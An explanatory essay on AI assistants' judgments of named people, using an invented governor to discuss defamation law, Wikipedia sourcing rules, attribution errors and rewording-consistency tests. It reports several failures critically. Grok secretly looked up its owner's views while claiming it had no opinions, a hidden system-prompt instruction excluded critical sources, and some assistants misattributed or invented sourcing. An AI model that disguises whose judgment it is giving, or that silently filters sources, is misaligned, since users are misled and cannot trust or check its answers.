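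Vetrugno sees German courts converging on the view that companies are liable for what their AI generates. He cites a Hamburg ruling about a chatbot's fabrication and a Hamm ruling under unfair competition law. The trend is real but at an early stage. PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* reports that the Frankfurt court accepted such liability in principle but rejected the surgeons' claim because it found the overview accurate when read in full. Germany's Federal Court of Justice may hear an appeal in the Hamm case, and the Munich ruling is a preliminary injunction, which the losing side can appeal.

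### Opinions as personal data

The Munich court did not apply the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) because the plaintiffs were companies and the regulation protects only natural persons. A European Calder could invoke it. The GDPR requires organizations to keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date, and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data. People can ask for a correction without proving malice or serious harm to their reputation.

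An opinion about a person can be personal data. In *Nowak* (2017), an Irish trainee accountant who had failed an exam asked to see his marked script. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that both his answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data, because personal data includes opinions and assessments as well as facts, if they relate to the person. The statement "Calder is dishonest" relates to Calder as directly as an examiner's comment relates to a candidate.

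The right to accurate data does not let people replace opinions they dislike. The court explained that a candidate can't use it to correct wrong answers after the exam. The examiner's comments would be inaccurate if, for example, somebody had mixed up the scripts or the comments did not record what the examiner thought. By analogy, Calder could demand that an assistant stop saying that the board fined her $120,000, but not that it call her honest.

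This reasoning is hard to apply to a model's opinion. A person's written assessment is an accurate record if it matches what that person thought. If an assistant calls someone "dishonest" and no person made that assessment, the record has nothing to match. A regulator could treat the statement as a new opinion and examine only the facts behind it, or could object that the assistant presents a judgment no one made. An answer that gives the facts and attributes the judgment to whoever made it would satisfy either approach.

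Correction is also technically difficult. A company can edit a database entry, but it can't find and change a single sentence about Calder inside a model. It can instead filter answers or give the model a corrected source. An answer that names Calder clearly contains personal data, but lawyers dispute whether a trained model contains personal data about the people it can describe. It is therefore uncertain whether a disposition to judge her counts as personal data if the model hasn't expressed it, and Calder would have trouble discovering that disposition anyway.

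The GDPR also requires EU countries to reconcile data protection with freedom of expression, and it provides for journalism exemptions that each country writes for itself. An AI company might claim an exemption when its assistant discusses a governor's record, but it would have a weaker case for an answer about a private landlord.

### Whether legal risk requires silence

The American suits are overwhelmingly about invented facts. Walters complained of an accusation of embezzlement, and Wolf River of a lawsuit that never happened. Of the 22 statements in Starbuck's case against Google, 21 describe accusations, convictions or events. The other, a judgment that he posed an unacceptable risk to children, rested on a criminal record that he says the AI made up. Starbuck also says that Bard would argue for his execution when asked, but he did not sue over that judgment.

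Keene objects to a few phrases that mix fact with characterization. "Kingpin" is colorful, but it is also a claim about rank in the drug trade, which he denies. The Munich case comes closest to a ruling against an opinion, and there too the AI had invented the basis for it.

A rule against verdicts would therefore have prevented very little of this. According to the complaint that The Volokh Conspiracy quotes, users who asked about Starbuck received a "biography" full of crimes. An assistant can write such a biography without saying whether its subject is a good person. Checking each accusation against a source would have helped far more than withholding judgment, and would also have protected the users.

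The absence of suits over pure opinions is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because major assistants often decline to judge politicians and may have given few opinions to sue over. If they began to call governors dishonest, some governors would probably sue, and even a weak case costs money to defend. Google spent about eight months trying to have Starbuck's suit dismissed and must now hand over evidence.

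Even so, a company sued over an opinion has a better chance of ending the case early. American judges can usually decide from the words and their context whether a statement implies a provable fact. If an answer states Calder's fine alongside a judgment of her late filing, the judge has everything needed to decide. But establishing what Google's employees knew about Starbuck requires emails and testimony.

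The law still gives companies reasons to prefer some judgments over others. An unexplained judgment of someone's character is the hardest to defend, because in the United States it may imply hidden facts and in England the company may have to explain who held it. A judgment of a documented act by a stated standard is easier to defend in both countries, and in Germany it at least avoids the false basis that defeated Google's defense.

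## Basing a judgment on sources

An assistant that attributes a judgment about Calder to a source has to tell the user who made it, on what grounds, and how many people share it. It can get this wrong by crediting the wrong person, leaving out the grounds, or presenting one columnist's opinion as the general view. Showing the facts behind an opinion reduces the legal risk and lets users judge the opinion for themselves.

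Wikipedia's volunteers have dealt with the same problem for about twenty years. In 2005, a hoax article on the site linked the journalist John Seigenthaler to the assassinations of John and Robert Kennedy, and nobody corrected it for about four months. Wikipedia now has stricter rules for living people than for almost any other subject.

### Wikipedia's rules for living people

Wikipedia's May 2024 policy on biographies of living persons requires editors to immediately remove any contentious claim about a living person that is unsourced or poorly sourced. The rule covers praise as well as criticism, and whoever wants to keep the claim must supply the evidence. A tabloid alone is not enough, nor is a blog or social media post unless the person wrote it about themselves and it is not unduly self-serving. Dustin Lloyd's campaign page, which may have changed a chatbot's recommendation, would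 be a weak source under this policy.

The policy illustrates its rule on allegations with a politician who denies having an affair after several major newspapers report one. Editors may write that the politician faced the allegation, but not that the affair happened, and they must include the denial. If they can't find multiple reliable third-party sources, they leave the allegation out. They must presume that a person accused of a crime is innocent until a court convicts them, and if the person isn't a public figure, they must seriously consider omitting the accusation. The bribery lawsuit would therefore belong in an article about Calder if several newspapers had covered it, but a similar accusation against a landlord probably would not.

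Under Wikipedia's neutrality rules, an editor can't write "Calder is dishonest" in the encyclopedia's own voice, but can report that a named newspaper called her dishonest. Editors also shouldn't present facts as opinions. "Critics claim that the ethics board fined her" would cast doubt on a fine that nobody disputes.

Each view gets space in proportion to its prominence in reliable published sources, and the views of tiny minorities usually get none. Popularity with the public doesn't count. Stray's approval test would include any position that many people hold. If most voters distrusted Calder while most newspapers defended her, the two methods would produce different summaries. An assistant can report both views as long as it says which group holds which view.

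### What a chatbot can borrow

An assistant can follow many of these rules as it writes. It can require a source for any damaging claim, name whoever holds an opinion, include denials, and say less about private citizens.

The ban on original synthesis is harder to adopt. Wikipedia bars its editors from combining sources to reach a conclusion that none of them contains, but assistants combine sources in almost every answer. Google's AI Overview did so in the Munich case, when it connected a publisher to companies that ran subscription traps. A narrower rule would still help. It would let an assistant summarize several sources together but require any damaging conclusion about a person to appear in at least one of them.

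Wikipedia also bars editors from using court records and other public documents to support claims about a living person, except to supplement a reliable secondary source that has discussed them. Amateurs can misread a legal filing or attach it to someone else with the same name, and so can a model. The ethics board's decision is still the best evidence of Calder's fine, so an assistant could use a news report to confirm that the decision concerns this Ann Calder, then take the amount and the exact finding from the decision itself.

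A chatbot's answers don't have editors to maintain them, as Wikipedia's articles do. Every Wikipedia article has a public edit history and a page where editors argue about it. Editors who can't agree about a living person can take the dispute to Wikipedia's biographies of living persons noticeboard, and the subjects of articles may sometimes make corrections themselves. A chatbot writes a new answer for each user, and nobody reviews it first. If an editor changes "$120,000" to "$12,000" in Calder's article, every later reader sees the correction, but a user who notices the same mistake in a chat may correct it only in that conversation. To get a similar benefit, a developer would need a public channel for reporting errors about named people and a published record of what it changed in response.

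In March 2026, Wikipedia's editors banned the use of language models to write or rewrite articles, with some exceptions, because the resulting text tends to violate the site's core content policies (SiliconANGLE, *Wikipedia cracks down on contributors using AI to generate content*, 2026). The editors were responding to text that contributors submitted, which may be worse than what a carefully designed assistant would write. Still, a developer shouldn't assume that putting Wikipedia's policies in a system prompt will make a model follow them.

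### Weighing a court, a poll, historians and a columnist

The sources on Calder cover different questions, which is a reason for a developer not to rank them by authority, with courts at the top and columnists at the bottom.

| Source | What it can establish | What it leaves open | What the assistant should add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court or ethics board | That she broke a particular rule | Her character, and often her motive | Any appeal |
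| Poll | How many people held an opinion of her at the time | Whether they were right | The date, the sample and the question |
| Panel of historians | How specialists compare her with other governors | How people with other priorities would compare them | Who chose the panel, and its criteria |
| Columnist | One person's judgment and reasons | How many people agree | The columnist's name, and any tie to her or a rival |

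Suppose a court finds that Calder took no bribes, but 60 percent of voters still believe that she did. The assistant should rely on the court's finding to judge whether she took bribes, and treat the poll as evidence only of her reputation. Combining the two into "opinion is divided on whether she took bribes" would mislead the user about both the bribery allegation and her reputation. Courts also dismiss cases for reasons unrelated to whether the allegations are true, such as a missed deadline. If Calder's case had been dismissed for such a reason, the assistant should give the reason and not present the dismissal as proof of innocence.

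Historians can help most with leaders who left office long ago. They don't yet know how a sitting governor's housing law will turn out, and many of the relevant documents may still be private. If the user wants reasons, a columnist can be more useful than a panel's ranking, because the ranking reduces many judgments to one number.

Assistants also need to count distinct opinions rather than pages. A search might find nine pages calling Calder dishonest, of which six reprint the same syndicated column, two are press releases from her opponent, and one is a newspaper editorial. The assistant would then have found three opinions, one of them from a rival, so saying "nine sources call her dishonest" would be badly misleading.

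Wikipedia's editors watch for a related problem, circular reporting, in which a journalist copies a claim from Wikipedia and an editor then cites the journalist's article to support it. Chatbots can add a step to this process. They can pick up new text from Wikipedia within minutes, so they could repeat a false claim before an editor removed it. A reporter who relied on the chatbot could then publish the claim in a respectable source that Wikipedia could cite.

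Age matters more for some sources than for others. A fine from ten years ago is still good evidence that the person broke a rule then, but the assistant should give the year. A poll from before Calder's fine can't show how voters reacted to it. Old accusations need the most care. The assistant should look for the outcome and, if it finds none, give the date of its latest information.

### Three ways to write the answer

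A user asks again whether Governor Calder is honest. Calder is invented, and so are the newspapers, the columnist, the denial and the poll in these answers.

An unsourced verdict: "No, Governor Calder isn't honest."

A "some say" answer: "Some people say Governor Calder is dishonest, while others consider her a person of integrity."

An attributed answer might read: "The state ethics board fined Calder $12,000 for late disclosures. In an October editorial, the *Capital Ledger* called this a breach of trust. Ana Ruiz, a columnist at the *Tribune*, blamed a clerical mistake and noted that Calder eventually disclosed everything. A lawsuit accuses Calder of bribery, which she denies, and no court has ruled. In a September poll of 800 voters, 52 percent called her honest."

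The first answer gives no grounds, so the user can't tell whether the assistant is relying on the fine, the lawsuit or nothing. The second is almost impossible to get wrong, because some people say this about nearly every politician. It also suggests that opinion is evenly divided. The poll supports that here, since 52 percent of 800 people is within the margin of error of half, but the assistant could have written the same sentence if voters had split 90 to 10.

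The third answer lets users check each statement and weigh the reasons given. They can side with Ruiz if they think a clerical mistake excuses the delay, or with the *Ledger* if they expect better of a governor. The answer also separates the board's finding from the accusation no court has ruled on.

With one critic and one defender, the answer can make opinion about Calder look evenly divided. If eight of the state's ten main newspapers had criticized him, the assistant should mention that as well. The answer is also much longer and contains more statements that could be wrong. It is better than the other two only if the *Ledger* really published that editorial.

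### When the attribution is wrong

Assistants have often failed that condition. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. In late May and early June 2025, they asked 30 news questions in 14 languages and told the assistants to use the journalists' own broadcasters as sources where possible. They then rated 2,709 answers.

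Forty-five percent of the answers had at least one significant problem. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31 percent of answers. In these, the cited page didn't support the claim, the assistant gave no source, or the source it named was impossible to verify. Gemini had sourcing problems in 72 percent of its answers, compared with 24 percent for ChatGPT and 15 percent each for Copilot and Perplexity. Significant accuracy problems affected 20 percent of all answers.

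The journalists judged that 6 percent of answers had significant problems separating opinion from fact. On a separate measure, 6 percent added judgments that readers might attribute to the broadcaster. These figures are less reassuring than they look because many of the questions, such as how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, hardly called for opinions. The question "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?", asked when he was Hungary's prime minister, is a better guide to questions about Calder. Even without counting sourcing, 40 percent of the answers to it had significant problems, compared with 14 percent for a question about where Elon Musk is from.

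Some answers about Orbán looked properly attributed but misrepresented their sources. Perplexity wrote that the German news program *Tagesschau* describes his rule as authoritarian and illiberal, but the page it cited contained no such description. Gemini listed the Swedish broadcaster SVT among Orbán's critics, although SVT had only reported what other people said about him. These mistakes are unfair to the broadcasters and make the criticism seem broader than the evidence shows, because readers give extra weight to a news organization that doesn't usually take sides.

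When Radio France asked Gemini whether Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini treated a satirical radio segment as evidence, altered a quote from it, and linked to a British newspaper's video instead of the segment. It also cited a Wikipedia page for the claim that the gesture was one of Musk's appeals to white supremacists. That page attributed the claim to "some media outlets" and cited a paywalled *Le Monde* article, so a reader who checked these sources might never learn whose opinion it was.

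Perplexity made the opposite mistake when a Georgian broadcaster asked the same question. It found nothing about a salute on the broadcaster's site and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, Musk had not made one. An assistant that found no coverage of the lawsuit against Calder could likewise report that the press had cleared her.

The study probably overstates how often such errors occur today. The instruction to use a particular broadcaster may have encouraged Gemini to claim sources it didn't have, and the broadcasters were judging how assistants used their own work, in which they have a commercial interest. The models are also more than a year old, and assistants were already improving. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51 percent in an earlier round to 37 percent. The types of error are still worth testing for, and the toolkit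 that BBC/EBU published with the study lists many of them, including invented links and sourcing claims that nobody can verify.

### Estimating public opinion from memory

An assistant that reports how widely people share a judgment needs a real poll. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) examines models' own estimates of public opinion. During the 2024 US presidential campaign, researchers asked models almost every day to predict what percentage of voters in an exit poll would report a favorable opinion of each candidate. The paper compares these predictions with five published surveys conducted between July and October.

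All nine model configurations with usable answers overestimated Kamala Harris's favorability. The median prediction was about 60 percent, 10 to 15 points above the survey average, and GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo predicted well over 80 percent. Errors for Donald Trump were mostly smaller, around 5 to 10 points, and their direction depended on the survey. An assistant using these estimates could have told users that Harris was widely popular when voters were almost evenly split.

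Internet access didn't reliably fix this. Models with web search changed their predictions more often, but they still overestimated Harris. But the prompt was only for a prediction and included no instruction to find a poll and report its result. For Calder, the assistant should find a poll and give the pollster, date and percentage. If it can't find one, it should leave out the claim about what most voters think.

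The surveys are an imperfect benchmark, because some covered all adults while the models were predicting the answers of people who would vote. That difference might explain a gap of a few points, but hardly one of 30. The predictions are also estimates of public opinion, so they don't show that a model prefers Harris. Parikh and colleagues suggest that the models had less training data about Harris, who became a presidential candidate only months before the election, than about Trump. If that is right, estimates for a state governor could be even less accurate.

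One model, Claude 3 Haiku, gave a numerical prediction of Trump's favorability but declined to give one for Harris's, even though the two questions differed only in the name.

### How Grok chose its sources

An answer can attribute every statement correctly and still mislead if someone has excluded critical sources beforehand. In February 2025, an xAI employee added an instruction to Grok's system prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. Someone who asked Grok about misinformation could then have seen links to the remaining sources, but no sign that others had been excluded.

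xAI co-founder Babuschkin said that Musk had no part in the change and that the system was "working as it should" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). That defense has some merit, but users found the instruction only by reading the prompt, and Grok's answers alone would have given them little evidence of it. A company that kept its prompt private, or filtered sources in its search tool, could exclude the same critics for much longer.

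In July 2025, Grok 4 relied too heavily on a single source. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, describes asking the model for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Its displayed reasoning included a statement that it had no personal opinions. The model then searched the web for Musk's stance and X for his posts on the subject, and answered "Israel".

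The one-word answer left out whose opinion Grok had consulted. "Elon Musk, whose company built me, supports Israel" would at least have shown the user that this was the view of one man, the company's owner. For another user, Grok searched for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, rather than whom Grok supported, Grok ignored the one-word limit and compared arguments from both sides.

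xAI's explanation matched the displayed reasoning. Asked what it thought, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinion, then looked for what xAI or Musk had said so that it could align itself with the company. Training a model to deny having opinions therefore doesn't guarantee that it will withhold one, since it may borrow somebody else's.

The company responded by adding an instruction to the prompt that Grok not base its answers on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. If a user asked for such preferences, Grok was to give its "own reasoned perspective". This addresses the owner's influence, but Grok may then give an unsourced opinion instead of a borrowed one. A developer who prefers attribution could instead have the model answer "Do you think Calder is honest?" by reporting who considers her honest, who doesn't, and why.

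### Is choosing sources already a judgment?

An assistant that quotes the *Capital Ledger* but not a popular radio host has decided whose opinion of Calder counts. Larry Sanger has raised this objection against Wikipedia, which he co-founded. In October 2025, The Signpost, a newspaper written by Wikipedia's volunteers, summarized his complaints, including that the site's list of generally unreliable outlets covers much of Fox News's reporting and all of the *New York Post*. Sanger wants articles to avoid taking sides on divisive topics, even when one side dominates universities and the mainstream media.

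Sanger is right that a list of approved outlets can tilt an answer. Two assistants with different lists could each describe Calder's reputation using only accurate quotes and leave their users with opposite impressions. But a developer can limit the problem by judging an outlet's reliability on facts separately from the prominence of its opinions. An assistant could refuse to rely on a careless newspaper for the claim that Calder took bribes, yet still report that the newspaper's editors consider her unfit for office, if they are among her best-known critics. Sanger's rule would mislead users if an assistant applied it to facts, for example by presenting both camps' versions of the bribery claim as equally credible after a court had ruled on it.

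The usual reply to the objection is that users can check the model's choice of sources when it is visible. But only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links, according to *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026). Checking can be hard even for professionals. A Swiss journalist in the BBC/EBU study found it nearly impossible to verify ChatGPT's figures on Chinese exports because many of them weren't on the cited pages.

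A few people can still protect everyone else if they can check something that applies to many answers. Most people who used Grok in February 2025 probably never read its system prompt, but they benefited when a few users did. A developer who relies on this reply should therefore publish the rules for choosing sources, including any list of excluded outlets, and link each claim to the page that supports it. If the rules excluded the local newspapers that defend Calder, her supporters could then object. They couldn't learn of the exclusion from the links in a single answer.

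## Testing whether a judgment survives rewording

The links in an answer about Calder can show where its claims came from, but not what the assistant would have said if the question had been worded differently. Suppose a voter asks, "Is Governor Calder honest?" and the assistant says no, but when a neighbor asks, "Would you say Governor Calder is honest?" it says yes. Calder's record is the same in both conversations, so if the answers lead the neighbors to vote differently, the difference comes from wording that neither of them thought about.

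That is unfair to the two users, who wanted an assessment of the governor and got one that depended on their phrasing. It is also unfair to Calder, whose reputation with each voter would depend on wording she had no part in and can't respond to. A court whose verdict depended on how the clerk read out the charge would not be judging the defendant. The argument is strongest for verdicts on character, because users can rarely check them.

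Consistency is a modest standard, though. An assistant that had picked up a false story could call Calder corrupt in every conversation, which would be worse than an inconsistent assistant that told some users the truth. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024) treats consistency as necessary but not sufficient, because a model also needs the right values. A model's consistency may also reflect where it was built. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026), the Chinese model DeepSeek supported China's position on Tibet and the South China Sea under every prompting method the researchers tried.

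A good judgment also changes when the evidence does, so a tester has to keep the evidence the same by asking all the questions within a short time and either switching off web search or giving the model the same pages each time. An assistant can pass the test by declining every question about Calder, so a good score doesn't prove that it has a judgment.

### Writing the questions

The tester starts with one question and writes rewordings that keep its meaning. This is hard because small changes can turn a question about Calder's honesty into one about something else.

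| Candidate wording | Use it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Would you say Governor Calder is honest?" | Yes | It asks for the same verdict |
| "Is Governor Calder an honest person?" | Yes | It asks for the same verdict |
| "Has Governor Calder ever lied?" | No | One lie makes the answer yes, and almost everyone has told one |
| "Can voters rely on Governor Calder?" | No | An honest governor can be unreliable |
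| "Is Governor Calder dishonest?" | Separately | "No" is now the favorable answer |
| "Governor Calder is honest, isn't she?" | Separately | It invites the model to agree |

Other people should check the list, since the person who wrote a rewording already knows what it was supposed to mean. Moore and colleagues had GPT-4 write the questions and rewordings for their data set, then read all 657 English rewordings on controversial American topics and removed three that subtly changed the meaning. They also asked fluent speakers of Chinese, German and Japanese whether the rewordings in each set meant the same thing. *Say It Another Way* (2025) describes a more systematic method, which generates rewordings from a list of minimal changes to the language and checks them with both human annotators and software.

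A model can look less stable than it is if rewordings are poorly checked for changes in meaning. In *Measuring LLMs’ Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompt* (Alhetelah and Ahmad, 2026), one author reviewed the rewordings and found that about 7 percent needed minor corrections. One published set begins with the question of whether higher education should be free for students and includes a rewording about whether it would be fair to make university "accessible without financial burden". Someone who favors generous grants for poor students could reasonably say no to the first and yes to the second. A model that gave those answers would be measured as less stable, even though both answers are sensible.

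### Measuring the noise

Chance alone can change the verdict on Calder, so the tester also sends the same question many times, each time in a new conversation. If the verdict changes as often with identical questions as with reworded ones, the wording isn't the cause.

Researchers often set the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of words, to zero. That reduces random variation between runs but doesn't eliminate it. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, cites measurements in which a model's accuracy varied by up to 15 percent between identical runs at temperature zero. People who use a chatbot's website can't change the temperature, so a developer who wants to know what they will read should test with the product's normal settings and accept more variation.

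### Coding the answers

Next, someone has to sort the answers into verdicts, which for Calder can simply be negative, positive or withheld. The tester should write the sorting rules before reading any answers, because many replies fall near a boundary. For example, the answer "She failed in her duty to file on time, but the record doesn't show whether she was dishonest" criticizes an act but doesn't give the verdict the user requested, so it counts as withheld. A program that searched for the word "dishonest" would wrongly count it as negative.

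Even careful readers can disagree about whether an answer is a refusal. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024), two authors labelled the same 100 answers in which models had not picked one of the options offered. They disagreed on 18, and in 10 of those only one of them had called the answer a refusal.

Rigid automatic scoring can make a model's answers look less stable than they are. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) compares software that looks for an answer in a fixed form with a second language model that reads the whole reply. On a set of test questions with known answers, Gemma 2's measured accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across prompt templates when the software did the scoring, but varied by only 0.17 when a language model did. Much of the apparent sensitivity came from correct answers in a form that the software didn't recognize.

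Model judges make mistakes too, so people should check a sample of their work. Alali and colleagues checked 60 labels and found 58 correct. *Whose Side Are You On?* (Osman, Kutlu and colleagues, 2026) used a model to classify replies to politicians' social media posts. Such replies are harder to interpret, and the human checkers agreed with the model on 31 of 35 direct replies and 28 of 35 comments that quoted a post. A 20 percent error rate could easily hide the effect of a rewording or be mistaken for it.

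### One set of answers, four flip rates

Suppose a tester asks a model about Calder's honesty in twelve different wordings, once each. Seven answers are negative, two are positive, and three withhold a verdict. The flip rate depends on what the tester counts as a flip.

| What the tester counts | Calculation | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that differ from the most common one | 5 of 12 | 42% |
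| Stated verdicts that differ from the most common verdict | 2 of 9 | 22% |
| Pairs of answers that differ in any way | 41 of 66 | 62% |
| Pairs with one negative and one positive verdict | 14 of 66 | 21% |

Twelve answers form 66 pairs (12 × 11 ÷ 2). The seven negative answers form 21 matching pairs, the two positive answers form one, and the three withheld answers form three. The other 41 pairs (66 − 25) don't match, and 14 of them (7 × 2) pair a negative answer with a positive one.

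All four figures are correct, but a reader who saw only "the flip rate was 22 percent" would form a very different opinion of the assistant from one who saw only "the flip rate was 62 percent." A company could announce the lower number, and a critic could publish the higher one. A report on stability therefore has to name its measure and, preferably, give the raw counts so that readers can calculate the other figures.

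The pair rates fit the fairness argument best because they compare the replies two users get. If two people pick different wordings at random from the twelve, they have a 62 percent chance of getting different kinds of reply and a 21 percent chance of getting opposite verdicts. Opposite verdicts are the more serious problem. A user who reads "I don't give verdicts on a politician's character" has learned less than one who reads "no", but the assistant hasn't told the two users contradictory things.

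Excluding withheld answers from the flip rate can reward evasion. If the assistant had declined to answer the two wordings that produced positive verdicts, the flip rate among stated verdicts would have dropped from 22 percent to zero. Yet five of the twelve users would get no verdict, and the other seven would read that Calder is dishonest. An assistant that withholds its verdict only when the verdict would be favorable is perfectly stable by this measure, but it treats the governor very unfairly.

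For the noise test, suppose the tester also sends the original wording twelve times and gets ten negative answers and two withheld ones. Of the 66 possible pairs of these answers, 20 differ, or 30 percent, so chance may account for about half of the 62 percent. None of the repeats produced a positive verdict, which suggests that the opposite verdicts come from the wording, although a larger test might show that they also occur by chance.

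Twelve answers are too few for a firm conclusion. If the nine stated verdicts were a random sample of what the assistant would say, the true share of minority verdicts could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 60 percent. Asking each wording ten times would give 120 answers and show whether one odd wording causes most of the flips or whether the verdict varies under every wording.

Some researchers use "flip" in a different sense. *Who Flips?* takes questions that a model has answered correctly, presents an argument for a wrong answer, and counts how often the model gives in. The rates for seven leading models ranged from 17.5 to 97.3 percent. These rates measure resistance to bad arguments on factual questions, so they aren't comparable to a flip rate for rewordings.

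### Two early studies that seem to disagree

Röttger and colleagues used the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 propositions such as "all authority should be questioned". It offers four answers, from strongly disagree to strongly agree, with no neutral option. They put each proposition to Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 ten times, with a slightly different introduction each time. Mistral gave contradictory answers on 14 propositions and GPT-3.5 on 23. For example, GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view".

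The researchers also had to press the models for an answer, because four of the ten never picked an option otherwise. For the rewording test, they told the models to choose "or I will lose my job". A forced-choice prompt like this can make a model look unstable by demanding an opinion it would not normally give. When the researchers removed the options and asked for free text, the models' positions changed again.

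Moore and colleagues reached a more favorable conclusion in the same year. The large models they tested were at least as consistent as people who had answered rewordings of the same questions. The test used about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Röttger and colleagues counted a proposition as contradictory if any of the ten introductions reversed the answer. If each introduction independently had a 4 percent chance of doing so, about a third of the propositions would show at least one reversal (1 − 0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.34), which lies between the results for Mistral and GPT-3.5. This estimate is rough because the actual reversals were concentrated on certain propositions, but it shows that a model can contradict itself on many questions while answering most wordings the same way. Moore and colleagues measured the average distance between a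 model's answers, which rare reversals barely change. Their conclusion also concerned models with at least 34 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), while Mistral 7B has about 7 billion.

The models were less consistent on controversial topics than on uncontroversial ones. Llama 3, for instance, answered related questions about women's rights in the same way but often contradicted itself on euthanasia. The human participants also varied more on some topics than on others. Questions about a governor with a popular law, a fine and an undecided lawsuit are probably more like questions about euthanasia than about women's rights, so a model may contradict itself about the governor too.

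An assistant needs to be more consistent than a person, because its users may assume that everyone gets the same answer. A person who contradicts themselves about Calder confuses only a few friends, who know what that person is like.

### Newer tests of rewording

Alhetelah and Ahmad wrote 200 opinion questions on technology, public policy, work and education, with five rewordings of each. They ran five models at a temperature of zero and required them to answer "Yes", "No" or "Neither". For each question, they calculated the share of answers that matched the most common one. DeepSeek Reasoner, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged about 90 or 91 percent. The Calder example scores 58 percent by this measure.

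A high score can be misleading if a model gives nearly everything the same answer. Imagine one that says yes to 90 percent of all questions. Even if it answered at random, two of its answers would match 82 percent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If the imaginary model's answers matched 88 percent of the time, its kappa would be (0.88 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, or just 0.33. Something similar seems to have happened with GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B, which had fairly high raw consistency but kappas of only 0.31, while the three steadier models scored between 0.64 and 0.67. A tester who asks about many politicians should report kappa as well, because an assistant that calls all of them honest will look very stable by raw consistency alone.

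Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest kappa of the five models and would usually give the same answer to a reworded question, but it agreed with each of the other models only 33 to 48 percent of the time. Rewording tests can't show which model is right. All five are also well behind current models.

Alali and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-5, on 24 issues such as the status of Tibet and the war in Ukraine. They asked each question directly in three wordings. Every model reversed its stance on at least one issue. GPT-5 did so only on Kashmir, while Mistral 7B did so on 11 issues. In 42 of the 216 combinations of model and issue, or 19 percent, at least one wording reversed the stance. Because the researchers set the temperature at 0.9 and asked each wording once, chance must have caused some of these reversals, but nobody can tell how many.

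They then tried four other ways of asking: adding an argument against the model's position, adding arguments for both sides, reversing the question, and translating it. The majority stance stayed the same throughout in 118 of the 216 combinations. In disputes between countries with different languages, translation reversed the stance in 36.7 percent of cases. GPT-4o mini favored Greece's claim to the disputed Aegean islands when asked in Greek and Turkey's when asked in Turkish. In a state where many voters speak Spanish, a tester should ask about Calder in Spanish too.

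Unlike a simple rewording, an added argument may justify a change of answer. GPT-5 answered that democratic aspirations were the main driver of the Arab Spring, then answered that they weren't when the question began with a short counterargument. If the argument contains evidence that the first answer didn't account for, the model should reconsider. But a sentence such as "Her opponents say Calder can't be trusted" contains no evidence about her honesty, so an assistant that judges her more harshly after reading it fails the test.

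*Whose Side Are You On?*, published in November 2026, comes closer to ordinary conversation. Osman and colleagues collected 4,600 posts by about 200 politicians in 23 countries. For each post, a model answered five multiple-choice questions about whether it agreed with, supported or felt favorable toward the post's position. The model also wrote a reply to the post and a comment to go above it when quoting it.

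The researchers examined 2,000 cases from one model, Gemma 3 12B, in detail. At least four of the five multiple-choice answers agreed in 73 percent of the cases. Among those cases, the multiple-choice stance matched the written reply only 59.8 percent of the time, and all three methods agreed in 48.9 percent. A model can therefore choose the same multiple-choice answer repeatedly and still express a different stance when it writes to a user, so developers whose users will read written replies should test those replies directly.

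Many of the disagreements were milder than outright reversals. Two researchers read 30 inconsistent cases, each with three responses. Of these responses, 22 expressed only weak or qualified agreement or disagreement, ten addressed a side issue, and nine cited a lack of information. The judge had mislabeled only three. When the researchers dropped neutral and unsure answers, agreement among Gemma's multiple-choice answers rose from 49.5 to 68.2 percent. In Calder's case, an assistant might sometimes withhold a verdict rather than reverse it.

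In seven of the 90 responses, the model judged a person, group or country instead of the proposal in the post. An assistant asked to assess Calder's housing law could make the same mistake and assess Calder instead.

### The same question for thirty days

Vasilyev's experiment includes the most repeated judgments about the conduct of living politicians. From September 13 to October 12, 2026, each of five chatbot configurations scored 40 actions by the last four US administrations, such as the Affordable Care Act and the 2017 tax cuts, twice a day in fresh chats, for a total of 12,000 scores. Vasilyev used the ordinary chat interfaces of Mistral's Vibe, Gemini Flash 3.6, Claude Sonnet 5, and Claude Opus 5 at two levels of effort.

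The scale ran from −5 to +5 and measured the effect on the US population over 50 years. The prompt defined each score by rough quantities. A score of +3 or −3, for example, meant 10,000 to 50,000 lives, 0.3 to 1 percent of national income, or a material effect on tens of millions of people. The models also gave their confidence and a short reason.

The scores were steady. On average, 94 percent of the scores for an action were within one point of its median. Two different configurations asked on the same day gave the same action opposite signs in 4.3 percent of pairs, and this rate ranged from 1.3 to 7.3 percent depending on which two configurations Vasilyev compared. In the invented Calder test, the rate was 21 percent. Three of the five configurations were versions of Claude, which tend to agree with one another, so models from a wider range of companies might have disagreed more often.

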